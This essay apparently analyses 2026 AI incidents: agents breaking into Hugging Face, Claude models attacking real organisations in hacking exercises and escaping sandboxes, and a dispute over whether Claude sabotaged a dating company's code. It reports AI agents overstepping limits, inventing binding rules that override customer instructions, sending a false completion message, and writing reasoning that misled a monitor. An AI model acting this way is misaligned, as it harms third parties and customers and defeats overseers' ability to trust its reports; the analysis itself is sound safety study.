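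METR's negative finding is stronger evidence the more closely the agents were monitored. If a company monitors 80% of its agents' runs, and its monitors catch 90% of serious attempts to gain power in those runs, it would notice 72% of such attempts. The chance of missing all of five unrelated attempts would be 0.28⁵, or about 0.2%, but a single attempt would go unnoticed 28% of the time. Detecting no attempts would therefore be good evidence that they were not common, but poor evidence that there had never been one. The calculation would not apply if an agent acted only where it knew nobody was monitoring.

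METR also found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, which should make an elaborate plan difficult to carry out without leaving a trace, though somebody still has to read it. On 5 July, OpenAI began to investigate its agents' activity because their traffic had caused an outage the day before. By then, agents had been using such message boards for weeks. New agents started the main message board late on 8 July, more than two days before the main attack, and one agent that came across it wrote in its chain of thought, "We've found other agents!" According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible for the break-in.

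## Claude's attacks on real systems and a revised diagnosis

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had attacked real organisations, with three organisations affected in total. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, attributed the attacks mainly to the models mistaking real targets for simulated ones. Anthropic withdrew that explanation on 9 September. By then its researchers had questioned the models, examined their activations and rerun them with altered evidence. The investigators at OpenAI had been unable to do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

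### The July account

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and bring back a piece of secret data. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the data.

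| Model | What it did to real systems | How it described them in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into one company's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised the company's name |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took user data from a company that shared a name with its fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |

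Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models, the internal research model, had stopped on its own. This explanation never fitted Opus 4.7 well. The July report acknowledged that in all four runs Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on.

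Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reverses the company's earlier diagnosis. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning means that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Recklessness means that it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

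The first search had also missed a case. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems in January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It has studied the January case less closely than the others.

### Reading the chain of thought

The researchers first read each model's actions alongside the reasoning that preceded them. At action 81 of nearly 1,900, Mythos 5 noticed that the public software registry it was using looked like the real internet. At action 82 it wrote that publishing its package on the real registry would be an attack and not acceptable, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners later installed the package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

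In July, Anthropic had interpreted this as an honest mistake. But a model that was set on finishing its task, and accepted any reason to continue, could have written the same words. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in three cases, about 1%. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

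So Mythos 5 was able to recognise the evidence, but something in the context of the run kept it from doing so. This could have been a legitimate reason, since the prompt had said there was no internet access, which justified giving less weight to signs of a real network. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated, and each realistic output was three times as likely on the real internet. Five independent outputs would multiply the odds of a real network by 3⁵, or 243, making it the more likely explanation. The actual outputs were weaker evidence than this because they were not independent: anyone who could simulate one registry convincingly could probably simulate others. Still, the prompt is a much better excuse for the model's early readings than for its later ones, especially as the model never tested its surroundings systematically.

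The internal research model ran such tests but still concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of its evidence from that period to be real, while the model's own reasoning had judged only 31% to be real. When the researchers replayed this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

Anthropic warns that models don't write down everything they are thinking. Even a complete record of what Mythos 5 wrote would not show whether its belief that it was in a simulation caused its actions or merely accompanied them.

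### Asking follow-up questions

The researchers also cut the transcripts off at chosen points, inserted a question from a human, and collected the model's answers. They could ask the same question at hundreds of points in a run, or ask it in different ways at the same point.

Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when Mythos 5 published the package. It rose again to about 40% after the software replaced the long history of the run with a summary for the second time. A summary adds no evidence that the network is real, so the rise suggests that the accumulated text was influencing the answers.

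The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that the target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

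Anthropic reasons that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. That is right, but the model may have had no settled belief to report and may have composed a new answer each time.

Opus 4.7 answered differently. It agreed in 89% of answers that its target was a real company, and claimed in 75% that it had permission. When the researchers asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had none. The internal research model also conceded, at least in part, that its reasoning had been biased. But the researchers' question had included the claim that this model was explaining away inconvenient evidence, and language models often agree with whatever a user suggests. Anthropic lists sensitivity to wording as the most significant limit of this method.

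### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling experiments don't depend on the model's account of itself. The researchers edited the evidence in a transcript, resampled the model's actions and had another model grade them. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the targets were simulated, stronger evidence that they were real should have made it attack less often.

They tested this at two points, once while Mythos 5 was exploring the network and once just before it committed to its plan. In some reruns they added signs of a real network, such as production details in a server's output, and in others they added signs of a simulation. When signs of a real network were added at the second point, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went outside the exercise in about 45% of those runs whichever signs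 it saw. At the earlier point it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, and the signs again had no significant effect.

Mythos 5 stopped trying to publish the package by its original route only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish.

For Opus 4.7, which already accepted that its target was real, the researchers varied both the evidence of reality and the evidence about permission.

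| What the researchers added for Opus 4.7 | Any action against the real target | More serious actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A forceful note in the user's message that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

The more serious actions were changing data, scanning the system and trying to get past its login. The rest were limited to reading pages or data. The percentages fit 48 runs per row, which would make the first column 33, 32, 11 and 0 runs. The difference between 33 and 32 is negligible, but a fall from 33 to 11 is far larger than chance would normally produce. Zero in 48 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

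The results for the two models support different diagnoses. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that anything it could reach was part of the exercise, and it mostly stopped when it learned otherwise. Its fault was not checking, and clear limits on the exercise would probably have prevented much of the harm. Evidence that a target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings but not what it did, so clearer signs would not have been a reliable safeguard.

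The experiment doesn't show that Mythos 5's beliefs had no effect on its actions. The model wrote "this may be real" in 88% of runs, but that doesn't mean it was 88% confident. It might have thought each time that the chance was only one in ten, and stopped when the added line made it certain, which would fit the data. The July account could be defended this way, but the second of Anthropic's two faults would remain, because an agent that accepts a one in ten chance of attacking strangers in order to finish an exercise is still reckless.

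The models also differ less than they appear to, because Mythos 5 did respond to instructions about permission. When the researchers reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns. If the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two models. An agent's recent actions can apparently outweigh an instruction it would have obeyed earlier.

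A separate incident also makes the effect of unambiguous evidence look less dependable. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that AISI later found the model kept attempting such attacks even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged the harm and carried on. This behaviour supports the diagnosis of recklessness more strongly than the September experiments do.

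Resampling also made the one reassuring event in the July report less reassuring. When the researchers restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of backing off, it would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

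This model was much more likely to stop when it had an approved way to do so. After the researchers added a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times in January, but a fault in the test software kept it from ending the task. Being unable to quit doesn't justify breaking into a stranger's computer, but these results suggest that test designers could easily prevent some of these attacks by providing a way to quit.

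The edited transcripts also have limits. In the longer reruns, a Claude model had to invent the network's replies, so the environment may have seemed unnatural. The reruns also began partway through the transcripts, and a model may continue bad behaviour simply because it is already in the text.

### Looking at the activations

Anthropic then examined the models' activations for signs of unexpressed doubts. It used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short descriptions, and a second tool that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

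In sentences where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the second tool found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested a real network for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model had explicitly mentioned a simulation. When the model answered follow-up questions by saying that its actions were harmless, the descriptions consistently portrayed it as rationalising in 4% of its answers.

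Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, which seems right. An autoencoder can invent things, and it may describe a page as real only because the page looks genuine. A description of rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing", may merely summarise the argument the model was writing. The internal research model provides better evidence, though still from few cases. Its answers consistently showed rationalisation in 10 of 210 cases where it said that it would spare a real target but kept going, and in none of the cases where it accepted that the target was real and stopped.

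Anthropic says that, of the four methods, it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is odd after what happened in July. Experience with a model's statements should teach researchers how they mislead, and the resampling experiments did the most to show that Mythos 5's statements had misled Anthropic. The company also says it has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, and this is better justified. If the grading model is too strict, it will be too strict in every condition, so the differences should mostly remain.

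### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what caused an action. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to spot misconduct. The July incidents show how an unfaithful chain of thought can make monitoring worse than it would be with no chain of thought.

Anthropic ran one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts after the event, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the attack. The model kept writing that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. GPT-5.6 Sol had likewise been too credulous about the agents in the Hugging Face attack. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

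But hiding the reasoning from monitors would not be a general solution. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model only because that model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. The model's tool calls and their results raised no alarm. It would be safer to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This would produce more false alarms, and Anthropic's figures don't show how many. The company's newer monitors, built to block escapes from test environments as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

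The influence of written reasoning on an agent's actions seems to vary even among one company's models. When the researchers began the internal research model's reasoning with a statement that its surroundings were real, it backed off in every rerun. It never backed off when the statement said they were simulated, and it did so in 14% of reruns after a neutral opening. So its written reasoning could steer its actions. Mythos 5 acted much the same even when different evidence greatly changed its written reasoning. The researchers used different procedures, putting words into one model's reasoning and changing the evidence given to the other. But the contrast may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether editing a model's thoughts about being tested changes its behaviour.

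METR (2025) raised a related doubt when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR found the claim imprecise about which tasks it covered, and did not think it applied to simple reasoning about misaligned goals or about being tested. It therefore thought some of Anthropic's conclusions about monitoring might be overconfident. The thought that a target might be real but the task comes first is similarly simple. A model could act on it without writing it down, even if it had to write out the technical parts of its plan.

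The evidence from 2026 points in the same direction but doesn't settle how common the problem is. Heidari and colleagues found that six open models showed internal signs of recognising a test but hardly ever mentioned it. In the Hugging Face attack, however, many agents wrote openly that nobody had intended what they were doing. A chain of thought that admits misconduct is therefore fairly good evidence of it, because a model has little reason to invent the admission. An innocent explanation is weaker evidence, particularly when the model needs one to continue.

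### Newer models in a simulated replica

To test whether newer models would behave the same way, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of their runs.

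This is weak evidence about how the models would treat real targets. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. Such a model might recognize simulations reliably and behave well on the real internet, or it might call everything a simulation whenever this is convenient, in which case it would attack real targets too. Runs in the replica can't show which is true, because the model could attack there in either case. They can also understate how harmfully a model would act, because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Testing directly how a model treats real targets would require a real target, which nobody can responsibly provide.

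Other features of the replica affect the absolute rates. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits. Comparing the models is more useful because they all faced the same kind of auditor, but Anthropic is cautious even about their exact ranking.

Its own figures justify that caution, since the newer models are better on most of these tests but not all. In a second scenario, where the models could finish ordinary programming work only by crossing the boundary of a sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The text describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but the accompanying chart gives 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers replayed the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 also went ahead almost every time at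 the point where the original attack began.

Mythos 5.1, which had scored zero on one test of sandbox escapes, did much worse on a later one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The ranking is the same as in September. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

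The reason the newer models do better is therefore uncertain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI studied the same incident and disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being tested. Both explanations could be true. To separate them, researchers could compare older and newer models on scenarios that are equally convincing to both, or suppress the internal signs of test recognition and see whether the good behaviour remains.

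### No warning and no single cause

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment of this severity. At the time, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". In the replica, Opus 4.8 took severely harmful actions in 39% of runs, less than half the rate of Mythos 5. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Adding one afterwards will catch this particular problem, but it does little to identify which other situations the audits are missing.

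The researchers also searched the training records for a root cause and did not find one. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 had justified reckless acts on the grounds that a website was simulated, which was true. A model that spends most of its training in simulations may learn to assume that it is in one. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, which would be unlikely if training were rewarding it.

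They did find one probable contributor. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without them, which employees found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time. The company now considers omitting those exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

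Biased reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, though. On a similar test across Claude models, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, better than Opus 4.6 and several other older models. Yet Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs in the replica, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6. Either the test measures biased reasoning poorly or something else, such as greater persistence or skill, made Mythos 5 more dangerous. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores in ways its trainers did not intend, explains much of the difference between models on sandbox escapes.

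### Anthropic as its own investigator

Anthropic was examining its own product. It chose the questions and the points at which to restart the models, and Claude models did part of the grading. It also stood to benefit from the finding that its newer models were better. But it publicly replaced an explanation that blamed the test set-up with one that blamed its models, which a company only protecting its reputation would be unlikely to do.

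Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can read it and dispute the interpretation, or show the outputs to other models. But they cannot repeat the resampling without access to Mythos 5, or the analysis of its activations without its weights. AISI's investigation is the best outside evidence so far, although it concerns a different incident.

METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. According to Anthropic, it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. This access is broader than what OpenAI gave METR and Redwood, whose investigators could not look beyond a fixed period. METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation by early November. Its report of 5 November covered how Anthropic uses AI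 in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

METR also published a review in October of what Anthropic had written about the risk of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Reviewers can find weak arguments this way, but they would need to run Mythos 5 again to check whether it really ignores evidence that its targets are real.

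## The dispute over whether Claude sabotaged its users' code

Anthropic could use Mythos 5's activations and training records to investigate the attacks, but its customers have much less evidence to examine. In late November 2026, several of them accused Claude of secretly damaging their software. Their evidence came from their own logs and, in several cases, from a rival company's model that had read their code.

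### The accusations and Anthropic's answer

The AI developer Pietro Schirano posted on 24 November that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. The post received nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Three days later, a pixel artist who posts as Astropulse compared two image models trained on his work. The one he built with Claude still drew broken figures after 24,000 training steps, while the one he built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon drew clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his explicit instructions and built something different from what it described, although all the tests had passed.

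The most detailed accusation came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper. He had asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged Keeper's code. According to Kozloski, Neon found that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone and deliberately damaged a model that estimates IQ.

Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he said some of the cases looked instead like "overcaution", Anthropic's term for Claude becoming too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Arbus also called Astropulse's comparison unfair because the Neon session "was started on top of Claude". If so, Neon could learn from Claude's mistakes, but Claude may still have made them.

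### What Anthropic had disclosed, and when

Many developers found the accusations plausible because Anthropic had once done something similar. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described safeguards that openly restricted help with hacking and sensitive biology. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the launch post listed three kinds of restricted request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another. A weaker model answered these requests, and the user was notified each time.

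The system card, a long technical document that accompanies each model, described a fourth restriction. It covered work on frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective without telling the user. It could do this by changing the prompt, slightly adjusting the model's weights, or using steering vectors, which push the model's activations in a chosen direction. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

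Anthropic disclosed the policy on the first day in a document few customers read, but it did not tell developers when it was weakening their answers. On 10 June it told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible, and said "We made the wrong tradeoff". Arbus said in November that the restriction had been hidden for two days.

Anthropic imposed a different kind of limit on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. In the launch post, quoted by Breunig (2026) in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Anthropic announced that it had limited some of the models' research skills during training, including improving the design of language models and optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. They were meant to be about as good as Claude Opus 5.5 in such areas. Anthropic also said that it didn't alter these skills while customers were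 using the models, and that a few topics would trigger a visible switch to Opus 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released model, a difference that such a limit would produce.

Neither restriction covers what happened at Keeper.

| | Hidden restriction in June | Training limit in November | Keeper's disputed code |
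|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5, listed as co-author |
| Dates | Two days from 9 June | From 9 November | 20–22 October |
| Subject | Building frontier language models | Certain AI research skills | Members' preferences about looks |

One critic reposted the original June system card as proof that Anthropic admits to sabotaging its users. The card shows that Anthropic was once willing to degrade answers covertly, which makes another hidden restriction easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that there was one in October.

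Two other episodes had damaged trust in the company. Earlier in 2026, developers complained for weeks that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had become worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied nothing was wrong, then admitted to a series of engineering mistakes. This is a reason to doubt a quick denial from Anthropic, but it also shows that a serious decline can happen without anyone intending it. Around the end of June, an independent developer found that Claude Code was hiding a marker in an ordinary line about the date, according to the security company Malwarebytes. Anthropic could use the marker to learn something about how the user was connecting. The marker did not damage anyone's code, but it showed that the company's software could send signals its users would not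 notice.

### Keeper's record and four explanations

Kozloski then published a timeline. An engineer had compiled it from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and the code's history, and Neon had summarised it. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) gives the fullest account of the timeline and the replies.

There are at least four possible explanations for what the timeline describes:

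- **Trained sabotage:** Anthropic trained Claude to damage certain kinds of work.
- **Undisclosed instruction:** a hidden prompt or setting told Claude to exclude these preferences.
- **Invented rule:** Claude decided for itself that skin tone was off limits and then treated its decision as binding.
- **Ordinary error:** Claude misunderstood something, lost track of it or wrote faulty code.

Claude had divided the work among several helper agents, so different agents took some of the steps below.

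| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to the record | Which explanations it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 20 October | Keeper's staff ask Claude to test every preference about looks and keep each one unless it hurts accuracy; Claude agrees | Makes a misunderstanding of the request less likely |
| 20 October | Within about 90 minutes, one helper shelves ethnicity as a "protected trait" and another adds skin tone | Fits an invented rule best; training or a hidden instruction could also produce it |
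| 22 October | A shortened update for Keeper's leaders no longer mentions skin tone | Fits sabotage, but also careless summarising |
| 22 October | Claude tells the engineer that skin-tone preferences will stay; hours later a review agent says a human should decide, and another agent deletes them | Fits badly coordinated agents; a shared plan to sabotage would hardly include the objection |
| 22 October | Claude tells the engineer that "the fix drops those preferences" | Counts against covert sabotage |
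| 19 November | Claude drafts a message saying every preference is in; 11 minutes later it notes that one in seven sampled members has no usable preferences about looks | Fits deception, but also a failure to check |
| 20 November | A different agent applies the rule to a new task | Fits a rule passed on in the project's files, or a hidden instruction that reaches every agent |

The damage looks partly like ordinary error. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who wanted "light skin and blue eyes" lost the blue eyes as well. It also discarded preferences that mentioned features the matching model didn't track, such as freckles, which a crude filter would explain but an objection to racial preferences would not.

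An invented rule combined with a badly written filter therefore seems the most likely explanation. It accounts for the reason the helpers gave, the openness with the engineer and the loss of unrelated preferences, without assuming a secret programme at Anthropic.

Training probably still played a part. Anthropic trains its models to be careful about discrimination, privacy and the law, which is probably where Claude got the idea that skin tone is a protected trait. Breunig thinks many of the complaints arise when Claude falls back on such defaults. Arbus's denial and Kozloski's complaint could then both be partly accurate, because Anthropic may have trained Claude to be cautious without ever meaning that caution to override a customer's instructions.

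The hardest explanation for Keeper to rule out is an undisclosed setting at Anthropic. Keeper can read the instructions that Claude gave its helpers, but a steering vector leaves no text in a customer's logs. On 25 November, Arbus said Anthropic does not "degrade answers about AI research at serving time", but that denial does not cover dating preferences. His later statement that the company is "not in the practice of intentionally disrupting users' work" is broader, but outsiders cannot check it.

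### What the log settles

If the exhibits are genuine, the log shows that Claude departed from an instruction. Keeper's machine-learning lead had allowed a preference to be left out only if it hurt accuracy, and the agents removed skin tone for a different reason. The log also shows that the message Claude drafted on 19 November was false.

Whether Claude knew it was false is a separate question. Kozloski said that Claude was lying, citing its note about the missing preferences. But Claude wrote that note 11 minutes after the draft, so the note can't show what it knew beforehand. The 22 October message is better evidence, because in it Claude told the engineer that the preferences were gone. However, Claude sent that message four weeks before the draft, and an agent may not have access to what it wrote in an earlier session. To settle the question, Keeper would need to publish the complete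 input that the model received just before it wrote the draft. If that input included the October message, it would be harder to believe that Claude made an honest mistake.

"Silently" is also too strong. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer about the change and had mentioned it in one line of the summary attached to the code, though nobody noticed. Kozloski replied that only an automated program had read every line, at a company that ships about a million lines a week, and that nobody had asked for the rule anyway. His second point is a good defense of Keeper, since a customer should not have to search for rules it never requested. But Claude did disclose the change, however briefly, which suggests it was not trying hard to hide it.

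The accusation about the IQ model has much less evidence behind it. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* notes that Kozloski had not released the logs for it, although he had offered to show researchers his evidence for the other claims by sharing his screen. The timeline can't support the IQ claim, and people who already suspected sabotage chose its seven dated steps.

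### Rules that outlive the agent that made them

Other developers described similar problems. Youssof Al Toukhi, who runs a mobile games studio, said Claude had treated a four-day-old draft consultation paper as law and broken advertising measurement for 60% of his test players. His audit found 58 such policies in the game and attributed about 40 of them to AI agents and the rest to colleagues or to features nobody had built yet.

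A developer called Wappy found that Claude had written fixed limits into his software, and that later Claude sessions treated them as limits they could not cross. This resembles the last entry in Keeper's timeline. One agent makes a cautious choice and records it, and the next reads the record as a requirement, so the final result can come about without any agent intending it.

Breunig's experience suggests that the problem isn't specific to Claude. During some unusual experiments, Claude sometimes responded to an offhand remark by changing several variables in the next run without telling him. He largely fixed this by instructing it to change one thing at a time. He had seen similar behaviour in OpenAI's GPT models, in the Chinese model GLM, and even in models whose safety training had been removed. He blames developers for building agents that make many decisions without asking, which they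 do because users complain when agents ask too often. If he is right, whether a customer sees initiative or sabotage depends on whether they agree with the agent's decisions.

Research can also fail more visibly. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's own system card, Mythos 5.2 gave up without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A developer whose project stalls for this reason has a legitimate complaint, but giving up openly is a different problem from secretly spoiling the work and needs a different fix.

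Anthropic's standard tests may not measure this kind of overcaution. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". Keeper's agents accepted the request without refusing any of it, then narrowed it over several days, which a test of single answers would miss.

### Asking another model to look for sabotage

Kozloski said he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Wappy asked Neon to find where Claude had added "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and Neon classified 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater". Large software projects usually contain odd limits and unexplained decisions, so a model told what to find will usually report something.

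As an example with invented numbers, suppose an auditing model reports sabotage in 90% of sabotaged projects, but also in 60% of projects that are merely faulty. If 10 of 1,000 projects have been sabotaged and the other 990 are merely faulty, the prior probability of sabotage is 1%. The auditor reports sabotage in 9 of the 10 and in 594 of the 990. Only 9 of its 603 reports are correct, so a report should raise a developer's estimate of the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 1.5%.

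Suppose the auditor doesn't know what anyone suspects or which model wrote the code, and this reduces false reports from 60% to 5%. If the auditor still catches 90% of the sabotaged projects, a report of sabotage is much stronger evidence than it was before.

| Probability of sabotage before the audit | After a report from the primed auditor | After a report from the blinded auditor |
|---|---|---|
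| 1% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 30% | 39% | 89% |

The primed auditor's report should barely change anyone's view of whether sabotage occurred, even if they already half expected it. Social media makes the problem worse because developers who are told of sabotage have more reason to post than those who aren't. If 1,000 developers whose projects were faulty but not sabotaged ran the primed audit, about 600 would be told of sabotage.

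The choice of prior matters even with a blinded auditor. The June episode is a reason to assume a higher prior probability of sabotage for work on frontier language models, but there is also evidence for a lower one. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave four earlier Claude models chances to undermine safety research, and that none did so unprompted. When the researchers started a model partway through a sabotaged task, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time. The four models did not include Opus 5.5, and they may have recognised the tests.

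A primed audit is still useful for finding things to check. Neon led Keeper to a rule that was in the code, and the company could confirm this without trusting Neon by reading the change and testing it. But the finding that Claude added the rule as sabotage depends on trusting Neon, and the word "sabotage" came from Kozloski's question.

### Asking Claude to confess

Some users asked Claude directly. When one pressed it about the Keeper story, Claude replied, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", but added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. The reply is almost useless as evidence, because the Claude instance that gave it had not worked on Keeper's code and had no memory of the sessions in which that work was done. It was giving an opinion on a news story to someone who plainly wanted it to agree.

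Asking the agent that did the work is better, but Breunig argues its apology proves nothing either. He writes that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even when it made a good choice, and that anyone can check this by pretending to be angry about good work. If a model confesses equally often whether or not it has done anything wrong, its confession should not change the probability of sabotage. Schirano said Claude would admit to "a mistake" without explaining it, which is what we would expect if Breunig is right.

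Breunig also points out that Anthropic's researchers distrust what the model says about itself. Mythos 5.2 endorsed the document that describes its intended character, but added in every response that nobody should trust this endorsement, since Anthropic had trained it on the document. Some of its answers about its own welfare repeated text available on the internet almost word for word.

Asking a model why it did something can still help to find the cause. Breunig recommends it because the model will often point to a forgotten remark hundreds of lines earlier, which the user can then look up. An agent at Keeper, for example, might have replied that an earlier note listed skin tone as protected. If the user found that note, it would be evidence of the cause, whatever the agent said about its motives.

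### A test that could decide it

When Breunig wrote on 27 November, he had seen no full transcripts and no experiment that others could repeat. Arbus asked Astropulse for the identifiers of his sessions, and Astropulse answered the next day that he was collecting the material. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent critic of AI caution, asked Anthropic for independent benchmarks or audits. A good experiment would not need Anthropic's help for most of its steps:

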